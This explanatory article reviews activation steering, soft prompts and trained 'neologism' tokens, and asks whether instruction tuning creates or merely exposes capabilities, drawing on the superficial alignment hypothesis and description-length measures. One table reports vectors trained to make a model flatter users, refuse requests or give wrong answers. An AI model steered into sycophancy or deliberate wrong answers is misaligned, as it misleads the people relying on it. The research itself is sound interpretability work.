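# Steering directions in language models and whether instruction tuning creates or exposes them

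## What is a steering direction, and what does instruction tuning change?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without changing its weights, the parameters learned in training. A researcher finds a vector (a list of numbers) associated with a behaviour, such as explaining by analogy or refusing a request, and adds it to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it produces text. This often makes the behaviour more frequent, but how reliably it does so varies considerably with the behaviour and the model.

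Instruction tuning is a second round of training that turns a predictor of text into a model that answers requests. Steering can help show what that training changes. If a vector makes the tuned model refuse requests, and the same vector also produces refusals in the model from before tuning, then tuning probably did not create refusal from scratch. This inference depends on what kind of object the vector is and on what text the supposedly untuned model had already been trained on.

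### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first uses a table to replace each token with an embedding, a vector of fixed length. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, that vector has 2,304 numbers (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). The vector then passes through 26 layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received.

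The running sum is called the residual stream. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the hidden state for each token, the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Here, an activation is the value of that sum for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

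Steering works because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at layer 12, every later layer receives it as it would the output of an earlier layer.

### Computing a vector and adding it

The commonest recipe needs two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behaviour and one that does not. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, asked models to explain the same concepts either technically or by analogy, and recorded the activation h at the last token of each prompt. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

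v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

Averaging cancels most of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the topic, and keeps whatever separates the two sets. (It keeps all of it, including differences nobody wanted, such as the wording of the request.)

Suppose each activation has only three numbers. Two analogy prompts give (3, 6, 2) and (5, 4, 0), which average to (4, 5, 1), and two technical prompts give (0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 1), which average to (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (3, 4, 0). The third number varies between prompts, but its average is the same in both groups, so it is 0 in v.

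To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation that a new prompt produces:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering coefficient. If the new activation is (2, 1, 5), then α = 1 gives (5, 5, 5) and α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 3, 5). A negative coefficient moves the activation in the opposite direction, so α = −1 gives (−1, −3, 5).

Some methods let α depend on the input. For instructions about format, Stolfo and colleagues first scale v to length one, which in the example gives u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). They then add enough of u to bring the activation's level along u to what is typical for prompts that contain the instruction. The average "with" activation (4, 5, 1) measures 6.4 along u and the new activation (2, 1, 5) measures 2.0, so they would add 4.4u to get (4.64, 4.52, 5). They do this at a single layer and at every token position, partly because models tend to follow an instruction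 less closely as a text gets longer.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that the average difference is the best single steering vector as measured by mean squared error. Let d be the difference between the two activations of a matched pair of examples. Shifting the "without" activation by a vector v leaves a squared error of ‖d − v‖². To minimise the mean of this error over all pairs, set its derivative to zero, which gives v = mean(d), the formula above.

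Another method uses the first principal component of the differences, the direction in which they vary most, but this direction can be badly wrong. If the toy activations are paired in the order given, the differences are (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −1). They vary only in the third number, so the principal component is (0, 0, 1), at right angles to the shift that the pairs share. Im and Li observed similar near-right angles in real activations. However, their theorem concerns distances between activations and doesn't guarantee any effect on the model's output, which only experiments can establish.

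The method is recent. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made a frozen model reproduce a chosen sentence. In 2023, Turner and colleagues avoided this training by subtracting the activations of contrasting prompts. That same year, Zou and colleagues treated directions for concepts such as honesty as a general tool for reading and controlling models, and introduced the principal-component recipe. Most of the evidence on base and tuned models comes from later work.

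Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) is 24/25 = 0.96. With thousands of coordinates, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to zero (typically within about 0.02 for 2,304 coordinates), so even 0.4 is far from chance.

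KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q, as the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes. Computing it between next-token probabilities with and without steering shows whether a vector changes the output, but a vector that makes the model write gibberish also produces a high KL divergence.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning by freezing each chosen weight matrix and training only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. This addition multiplies the activation, so its effect depends on the input, whereas steering with a fixed α adds the same vector every time.

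### Two senses of "low-dimensional"

Writers on steering often call it a one-dimensional or low-dimensional intervention, and the phrase covers two quite different claims.

A single vector spans one dimension. Once a researcher fixes its direction, only α can vary, and every possible steered activation lies on one line through h. But the vector has 2,304 coordinates in Gemma-2-2B, and training by gradient descent can set each of them independently, so the vector has 2,304 free parameters.

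The gap widens when there is a vector for every layer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family has 28 layers (Qwen Team, 2024, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*). *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang et al., 2024) gives 1,536 numbers per activation for the coding model of the same size, which uses the Qwen2.5 architecture. One vector per layer therefore makes 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 trainable numbers, or about one for every 35,000 weights in the model. That is a very small number for fine-tuning, but it is enough to hold a lot of information about a task.

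The difference between extracted and trained vectors matters when steering is used as evidence of what a model already contained. An extracted vector's coordinates come from the model's own activations, and researchers usually tune only α and the layer. If such a vector works, the model must already have had machinery that responds to it. A trained vector also relies on existing machinery, since the weights stay fixed, but the training examples shape all of its coordinates, so some of its success may come from information the optimiser added to the vector. In both cases, the later layers are nonlinear, so the effects on the output are not confined to a line, and the same shift can affect different inputs differently.

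### Instruction tuning as a stage of training

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Instruction tuning comes next and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model still predicts tokens, but on examples that pair a request with a good answer. A preference stage often follows, in which developers reward answers that people, or a model trained on people's judgements, rate more highly.

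Instruction tuning uses far less data than pretraining. The Qwen Team pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on just over a million examples before two rounds of reinforcement learning. Even if each of a million examples had filled the 32,768-token window, one pass through them would come to about 33 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the pretraining text. A small amount of data can still change a model a great deal, so the size of the dataset doesn't show how much tuning adds.

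Instruction tuning changes a model's weights, which can affect a steering direction in two ways. The early layers may write more or less along the direction for a given prompt, and the later layers may respond differently to what is written there. A base model could therefore contain a recognisable direction for some behaviour and still not act on it, because the later layers don't connect it to the output.

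Instruction tuning also teaches a model a conversation format. Developers wrap each turn in special marker tokens, which appear many times in the tuning data but may be absent from the base model's training data. Researchers comparing the two models must choose a prompt format for each, and that choice can change the results more than the effect under study does.

### Why "base model" is no longer a clean category

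The natural way to find out what instruction tuning does is to compare a tuned model with its base model. This works best if the base model has seen no more instructions than ordinary web pages contain, but many current base models have seen more.

Qwen2, the 2024 predecessor of Qwen2.5, is the clearest example because its developers disclosed the practice. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to improve instruction-following, as had been done for earlier Qwen models. They also used Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. They describe base models as "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences", which means that the models have skipped a later stage of training but does not limit what pretraining can include.

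The evidence for Qwen2.5 is less direct. The Qwen Team does not use the words "instruction data" to describe its pretraining data, but it reports adding training data from Qwen2.5-Math, a sister family for mathematics, and synthetic text written by two instruction-tuned models. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that the mathematical data included question-answer pairs that instruction-tuned models had extracted from existing documents or invented, in a pretraining corpus that grew from 700 billion tokens to more than a trillion. The Qwen2.5 base models were therefore very likely trained on a good deal of question-and-answer text, though nobody outside Alibaba can say how much.

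Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding format and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, answered least often, so Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model.

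They also tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question, 23.8% when four worked examples came first, and 0.0% when the question was put in a conversation template that the model apparently could not handle. They hypothesize that Alibaba had pretrained these models on questions and answers joined into continuous text. The test covers only mathematics, the subject in which Qwen2.5 saw the most data of this kind. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, also describes the Qwen2.5 series as strong at following instructions before any tuning.

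Researchers often use Gemma 2 as the clean contrast. Xu describes its base models as pure next-token predictors with no instruction data in the pretraining text, citing the Gemma Team. But the Gemma Team list web documents, code and science articles among their sources and don't say whether the data includes instruction data.

The Gemma Team report that they filtered the pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances", which may well affect how a base model responds to a harmful request even before any refusal training. They also trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which each model learned to match the probabilities that a larger model assigned to all possible next tokens, rather than learning from the actual next token alone. If the larger model had learned behaviors from instruction data, the smaller models could have learned some of them through distillation. Gemma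 2 may still have been trained on far less instruction-like text than Qwen2.5, but the published account does not establish that it was trained on none.

Since then the practice has become routine. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as further training between pretraining and instruction tuning, on a smaller, better mixture of data and at a falling learning rate. The mid-training mixture for OLMo 2, a fully open model, includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a public collection of instructions and answers. For OLMo 2's successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) kept question-answer pairs and chat transcripts out of the main pretraining stage and used them in later stages of training the base model, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test scores.

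Alibaba's later models go further. The pretraining text described in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains trillions of synthetic tokens, including question-answering and instructions. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes adding multi-turn transcripts of coding agents at mid-training. Question-answer pairs make up 46% of the pretraining mixture for the small mathematics model in *Limite 1B* (2026).

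Developers who do not deliberately add such data still cannot easily keep it out, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model but does not assume the same of Llama or Mistral.

A modern base model still differs from a chat model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, even though its family's pretraining data contained many instructions. It could still write usable text when a plain sentence introduced the question. Evidently, a model can see many questions and answers without learning the markers that separate the turns of a chat.

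Xu proposes replacing the binary split between "base" and "instruct" models with instruction exposure, the amount of instruction-like text in all of a model's training. That seems right as a description, but exposure is much harder to measure, because the developers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 do not publish the amounts. Its effect is also hard to isolate, because the two families differ in architecture, in the volume and filtering of their data and, for the smaller Gemma models, in distillation. If a direction steers one family's base models and not the other's, instruction exposure is a plausible reason, but so are several of these other differences.

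## What would it mean to expose a capability rather than create one?

Even with a perfectly clean base model, researchers could disagree about whether it already had a capability, because the phrase covers at least four claims. Take explanation by analogy, the behaviour that Xu studied. Someone who says that a base model already had it may mean any of these:

- The direction is readable. The model's activations differ along it, on average, between prompts that ask for an analogy and prompts that don't.
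- The direction is connected to the output. Adding the vector changes the next-token probabilities.
- The direction is causally effective. Adding the vector makes the model explain by analogy, in coherent text.
- The model has the skill. It can construct an analogy that fits, so the vector also works for concepts that nobody used to find it.

The claims get stronger down the list, and they need different evidence. Readability is the easiest to overstate, since subtracting one average from another nearly always gives some vector. A researcher has to check that the vector also separates prompts that did not go into the averages. (The order is not strictly logical. A trained vector can steer a base model even if the model's own activations never vary along it.)

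Instruction tuning could create a representation, a connection from that representation to the output, or a skill. If the tuned model passes the tests for all three, the base model's results on the same tests indicate which of them tuning had to add.

| Result in the base model | What tuning had to create |
|---|---|
| No readable direction | A representation, and probably a connection |
| A readable direction, but adding it does nothing or produces noise | A connection to the right outputs |
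| The vector works, but only on the inputs used to find it | A skill |
| The vector works on new inputs too | Possibly nothing: tuning may only make the behaviour more likely without a vector |

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, test the claim about skill by training a shift adapter. They call a capacity "actualized" if the adapter works on inputs that were absent from its training, and "memorized" if the gain holds only for the training items. Their tasks include a cipher that replaces the first letter of a word and a table that pairs words arbitrarily, and pretraining can't have taught a model the key to either.

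The cipher also shows a limit of the test. Its key has at most 26 entries, so an adapter that had stored them all could encode new words and pass, even though the base model never had the key. Success on new inputs is therefore good evidence that the base model already had a skill only if the vector is too small to store that skill.

### A model with two numbers

A toy model shows how two people can describe the same result in opposite ways. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for topic and one for explanation style, and tuning doesn't change the layers that compute them. Two analogy prompts give (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which average to (0, 3). Two technical prompts give (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (0, 2), which is twice the direction u = (0, 1). The base and tuned models compute the same activations, so they give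 the same v, and the cosine similarity between their directions is 1.

The models differ only in their readout, the step from activation to output. Each readout multiplies the activation h by a pair of weights w to get a score s = w · h. The probability that the model opens its answer with "Imagine" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A new technical prompt gives h = (−1, 1), and adding v changes h to (−1, 3).

| Model | Readout w | Score before and after | Probability before and after |
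|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0) | −1 and −1 | 27% and 27% |
| Tuned | (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | 50% and 88% |

The base model's readout multiplies style by zero, so it maps u to zero, and adding any multiple of v leaves the output unchanged. Explicitly prompting for an analogy doesn't change the output either, because the prompt only moves the activation along u. In the tuned model, adding v raises the probability from 50% to 88%.

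The base model already computed the analogy direction, and tuning did not change it. Tuning did create the ability to steer with that direction, by changing the second readout weight from 0 to 1. The disagreement is about whether "the capability" means the direction or the ability to steer with it. Comparing directions can't settle this, because the cosine similarity can be 1 whether the direction is fully connected to the readout or not connected at all.

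Training a steering vector on the base model by gradient descent, with a reward for analogy openings, would soon produce something like (3, 0), which takes the activation to (2, 1) and the probability to 88%. This vector is at right angles to u. It works by changing the topic coordinate, so its success doesn't show whether the base model can use the style direction.

Xu's results for Gemma 2 resemble the toy case, though less neatly. Xu could extract an analogy direction from every base model, but adding it to the Gemma 2 base models rarely produced analogies. Steering the 9-billion-parameter base model gave a KL divergence of at most 0.018 at any layer, compared with 0.094 at the best layer of the tuned model. These numbers suggest a weak connection, although Xu's discussion describes the divergence in Gemma 2 base models as high and the result as noise, which would mean a strong connection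 to the wrong outputs. Tuning also changed the representation, since the cosine similarity between base and tuned directions was only 0.37 to 0.66 in this family.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the view that tuning exposes what is already there is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, tuning a model to respond well to users) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. To test this, they tuned a model on 1,000 prompts and responses, partly from question-and-answer forums and partly written by hand, with varied prompts but a uniform style of response. According to Xu, the resulting model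 matched GPT-4's quality in 43% of cases.

The hypothesis is mostly about skill. Learning which format to use may well involve new connections, so the hypothesis is compatible with the toy model, where tuning builds a whole connection by changing one weight. Evidence that tuning connects a direction to the rest of the model is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

Later critics tested two readings of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took it to imply that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance, but found that performance on many tasks kept improving with much more tuning. Chen and colleagues, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), objected that earlier studies had shown that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but had not measured how much of alignment is superficial.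 They counted as superficial whatever a base model can do after training only its final linear layer, the same part that tuning changes in the toy model. By that standard, reasoning tasks such as grade-school mathematics needed more than superficial knowledge.

The disagreement is partly about what "small" means. A change can be small because it takes few examples, alters few weights, or alters only the last layer, and the original statement of the hypothesis does not specify which measure applies.

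### Why "latent" needs a limit on size

A more basic objection to inferring a latent capability from a successful intervention is that adding a large enough vector to the activations can make almost any network, even one that has learned nothing, do almost anything.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) study a network with one attention layer and random, untrained weights. For any target function in a broad class (roughly, those whose values don't change too abruptly between nearby inputs), they construct a soft prompt and prove that it makes the network approximate the function. The prompt depends on the function and on the particular random weights, but is the same for every query.

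The construction shows where the capability comes from. Hsu and Lai take n sample points x₁, …, xₙ with target values y₁, …, yₙ, and build one prompt vector for each pair. Attention compares the query x with every prompt vector and returns a weighted average:

f(x) ≈ Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

Here h sets how quickly the weight K falls with distance. If the prompt gives the value 10 at x = 0 and 20 at x = 1, a query halfway between them returns 15. The prompt supplies the function as a table of examples, which the network averages using a general method, so it would be odd to call that function latent in the random weights.

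Storing a function this way can take many prompt vectors. Hsu and Lai's error bound for n vectors shrinks as n^(−2α/(2α+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs actually vary and α, at most 1, measures how smooth the function is. If α = 1, halving the bound takes 4 times as many vectors when d = 2 and 64 times as many when d = 10. The vectors must also grow longer as n increases.

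The same objection applies to constant shifts. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, freeze a network's random weights and train only its biases, the constants added to the input of each hidden unit. They prove that a wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. This works because a very wide random layer almost certainly contains a small network close to the one wanted, and sufficiently negative biases switch off all the other units.

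The proof requires enormous widths, but the effect also appears at practical sizes. Williams and colleagues took one random network with 32,000 hidden units and learned a separate set of biases for each of seven image-classification tasks. On most tasks, it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, which had about 25 million trainable parameters. A vector in a language model's residual stream is more constrained. It typically has fewer coordinates than the next feed-forward block has hidden units, so it cannot set each unit's bias independently.

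What a prompt can make a transformer do depends on the network and the task. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove that there is a transformer that can approximate any sufficiently smooth mapping between sequences when given the right prompt. They also prove that, for a given single-layer transformer, there are datasets that no prompt of any length can make it memorise. This does not contradict Hsu and Lai, who approximate a function of one query token.

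Experiments show a similar mixture. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that soft prompts had some effect even on untrained networks, where no other kind of prefix worked. In the same study, a soft prompt could turn networks pretrained on flips of coins with random biases into optimal predictors for a single coin with a bias of 0.2, but not for a coin that might have either of two known biases. Some methods that changed the weights succeeded on the two-bias task. One explanation is that ordinary flips move a predictor's estimate towards a single bias, so pretraining never prepares it for a case where exactly two remain possible.

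A proof that a suitable prompt exists also does not show that gradient descent would find it, as *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out. In practice, researchers often assume something closer to the informal condition for prompt tuning in *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which is that the new task must be close enough to pretraining for the weights to contain the necessary circuits. That may be right for short prompts, but researchers who assume it cannot also use a soft prompt's success as evidence for it.

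### The shortest addition that works

The natural reply is to measure how much has to be added. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches it:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program for the task when the program can also read the weights θ of a given model. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis holds that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one when the program can read a pretrained model's weights.

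This definition answers the objection from universal approximation. A random network can also perform the task with a suitable prompt, but the prompt has to contain the function, so the program is long. Making δ explicit also lets the definition account for the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues, since the last few points of accuracy may need far more information than the first sixty.

The definition also handles the cipher. Specifying a complete substitution alphabet takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits, so a program for the cipher is short with or without a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as the amount by which it shortens the program, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), which is close to zero for the cipher. A short addition to the model is therefore evidence of a latent skill only when the task would be complex without the model. Nobody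 knows how to estimate C(T_δ) well for tasks such as mathematics, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not attempt it.

No algorithm can compute the conditional complexity exactly either, so they search for short programs and treat the lengths of the best ones as upper bounds. A program's length is the length of its Python script plus whatever it has to store: a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or the weights of an adapter. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length, and neither does the search that produced the program. A capability can therefore count as having low complexity even if finding the short program takes a great deal of computing.

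They tested three open models on grade-school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction-following. Most experiments used checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage, which for Olmo 3 comes before its developers added question-answer pairs and chat transcripts. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts. If this one was too, its text compressed to about 650 bits, because the script for prompting the model with examples takes up the other 3,704. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much larger ones did little better.

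Steering vectors can be measured in the same way. At 16 bits per number, a vector for Gemma-2-2B takes 36,864 bits, or 4.6 kilobytes, and one vector per layer for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 takes 86 kilobytes. These are small additions for tasks as complex as mathematics. An extracted vector may take even fewer bits, because a program can store the contrasting prompts and recompute the vector from them.

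Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared random, pretrained and tuned versions of the two smaller models. The best mathematics score they could get from a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 1.1%, against 67.6% from the pretrained one, so the theoretical power of random networks didn't help in practice. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score. The tuned models' scores hardly changed with programs longer than about 10,000 bits.

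Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this drop in length to be what it means for tuning to resurface earlier learning. But the tuning data included training data for the mathematics and instruction-following tests, and they acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. Tuning also raised the best scores, which for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics. Unless a better search would find a program that lifts the pretrained model to that level, tuning added some capability as well as exposing some.

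SmolLM3 also shows why the limit on size matters. Its pretrained version reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, which is about as large as the model itself (three billion weights at 16 bits each, or 48 billion bits). A program that large could replace the model entirely, so its success is very little evidence of what the model learned in pretraining.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not name a length at which adaptation stops being superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. The measure also does not depend on where the missing piece was. In the toy model, tuning changes a single weight, which takes 16 bits to write down. Measured by length, the base model therefore had almost everything, even though no amount of steering along u could have shown it.

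### Counting what a model learns from examples

A second formal approach measures the information that training puts into a model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one, which corresponds to exposing and creating. They show the model each training example once and, before updating it, record how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer, which is its loss on that example. From the total they subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

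EDL = Σ (loss before each update) − n × (test loss of the final model)

Suppose four answers take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to encode as training proceeds, and encoding each new answer with the final model takes 0.5 bits. The excess description length is 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits. If the labels are random, training can't improve predictions on new examples, so the expected excess description length is zero however long training runs.

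Eliciting a capability should take few bits. A model that can already add may still assign probability to both "4" and "a simple addition problem" as answers to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example can be enough to establish which kind of answer is wanted. Teaching a capability takes more bits because the examples have to cover what the model lacks. If a task has ten parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to cover them all. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect that, as the dataset grows, the excess length per example will fall steadily when training elicits a capability and rise at first when training teaches one.

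Learning an answer format can make this contrast harder to see. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", and the early drop looks like elicitation even if the model lacks the capability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens. Some of the jump to 72.2% with a 545-byte program may also reflect a model learning how to present an answer.

The most convincing support comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues controlled what the model already knew. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then trained it on a task that needed that skill. They report that the prior teaching changed the later training from teaching to elicitation and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They also report that small adapters fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter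 when eliciting, but only above about 1 bit when teaching.

*Bits That Count* finds that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

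Excess description length depends on the optimiser and its settings, so comparisons are fair only if these stay fixed. It also measures improvement in prediction without identifying what changed inside the model, and a new connection could take as few bits as a new habit of phrasing. So far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the preference stage that most chat models also go through.

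## How few numbers can steer a model through its input?

If a very small addition changes what a model does, the model probably already had most of what it needed for the new behavior. Some of the smallest additions that work are trained vectors placed among the word embeddings in the input. One such vector can shorten a model's answers. But one vector can also make a model recite several pages of text it has never seen, which makes it harder to infer from an addition's small size that the model already had what it needed.

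### Training a soft prompt

A model normally looks up one embedding for each token of its prompt. A soft prompt adds vectors e₁, …, eₙ that needn't match any word, so the input becomes (e₁, …, eₙ, x₁, …, xₗ), where the x's are the embeddings of the ordinary text. Wu, Hao and Mou (2025), in *Ultra-Low-Dimensional Prompt Tuning via Random Projection*, write the aim of training as finding the set of vectors E that maximises

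Σ log P(y | E, x)

over a dataset of inputs x and wanted answers y. The procedure is the usual one for neural networks, except for what it updates:

1. Give each vector a starting value, either random or copied from an existing word.
2. Join the vectors to an example input and run the frozen model on the result.
3. Compute the loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the wanted answer.
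4. Work backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change with each number in each vector.
5. Move those numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leave every weight as it was, and go on to the next example.

The calculation in step 4 runs through the frozen weights, so the weights determine which changes to a vector can help. The toy model with two numbers shows this. Its base version gave the technical prompt (−1, 1) a 27% chance of an answer that opens with "Imagine". Suppose attention simply adds a prompt vector e to that activation. Each training step is then

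e ← e + η(1 − p)w

where p is the current probability of the wanted opening, w is the readout and η is the step size. With w = (1, 0), η = 1 and e starting at zero, the vector becomes (0.73, 0) and then (1.30, 0), and the probability rises to 43% and then 57%. The second coordinate never moves, because the readout multiplies it by zero.

### One new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) reduced the soft prompt to a single vector and treated it as a new word. They added a new token, the neologism, to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google DeepMind. After each question they added "Give me a {neologism} answer", and they trained only the new token's embedding, which started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single".

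Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions from the LIMA dataset and had a strong language model answer each one three times in the wanted manner, which gave them 2,100 training examples. Each example also included a rejected answer showing Gemma's default behaviour. They trained the vector to make the wanted answer more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the rejected one.

They then tested the word on 100 other LIMA questions and measured what fraction of the way it moved Gemma's answers from the default toward the training answers. They also asked Gemma to describe the new word and put that description into the prompt instead of the vector. The last column of the table shows the result.

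| Wanted behaviour | Measure | Default | Training answers | Change reproduced by the vector | By Gemma's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | words | 778 | 1,512 | 36% | 39% |
| Short answers | words | 787 | 90 | 105% | 110% |
| One sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | score, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% |
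| Refusal | score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% |

The vector reproduced 92% of the change on average, and long answers were the only real failure. Since the description did no better there, the trouble may lie in getting this model to write at such length and not in the vector. The descriptions averaged 83%, so for most of these behaviours ordinary English had nearly the same effect. Evidently the vector mostly triggered things that Gemma could already do on request. (Frequent "like" is the exception, where the vector did something that Gemma's own account of it largely missed.)

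Some of these translations into English are strange. When asked for synonyms of the one-sentence word, Gemma gave "lack". Hewitt and colleagues then asked it for "a lack answer", and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median also fell from 37 to 4 in a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The method also worked for five more complex concepts, such as vocabulary about islands or payments. For four of them, the answers scored about as well as the training answers, which the other model had written after reading a description of the concept in words.

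*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared a new word with LoRA on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Training adjusted 4,096 numbers for the word and 3,407,872 for the LoRA adapter, 832 times as many. Both learned from the same answers to 1,030 LIMA questions, once to write answers under 50 words and once to write answers that a schoolchild could follow.

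| Method | Short answers: mean length | Change reproduced | Child-friendly answers: score out of 10 | Change reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 303 words | 0% | 3.0 | 0% |
| New word | 53 words | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346 words | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |
| Written instruction | 55 words | 94.8% | 6.9 | 85.7% |

The negative figure for LoRA is misleading because some of its answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which inflated the mean. Its median answer had 75.5 words, which corresponds to 86.9% of the change. Park and colleagues used the same learning rate and other settings for both methods, did not look for the best LoRA setup, and describe the comparison as limited for that reason. It is weak evidence that new words beat fine-tuning, but better evidence that 4,096 numbers are enough for this kind of behaviour. Here too, a plain instruction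 did as well or better.

A vector can also be trained on descriptions alone. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) took 20 paragraphs defining hallucination, a model's habit of stating plausible falsehoods, replaced the word "hallucinations" with a new token, and trained a single embedding for that token. They then told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct not to generate what the token stood for and asked it 1,000 trivia questions. Hallucinated answers fell from 28.7% to 21.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer far more often. Of the answers it attempted, 45% were correct with the token and 47% without it. The vector made the model more cautious but no better at telling in advance which of its answers would be wrong. Giving the model the 20 paragraphs to read produced almost the same percentages.

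### Combining several behaviours

New words are convenient only if a user can combine several in one prompt, and they don't automatically work together. When Park and colleagues used both of their new words to ask for a short, child-friendly answer, the share of the change in child-friendliness that was reproduced fell from 69.2% to 23.4%.

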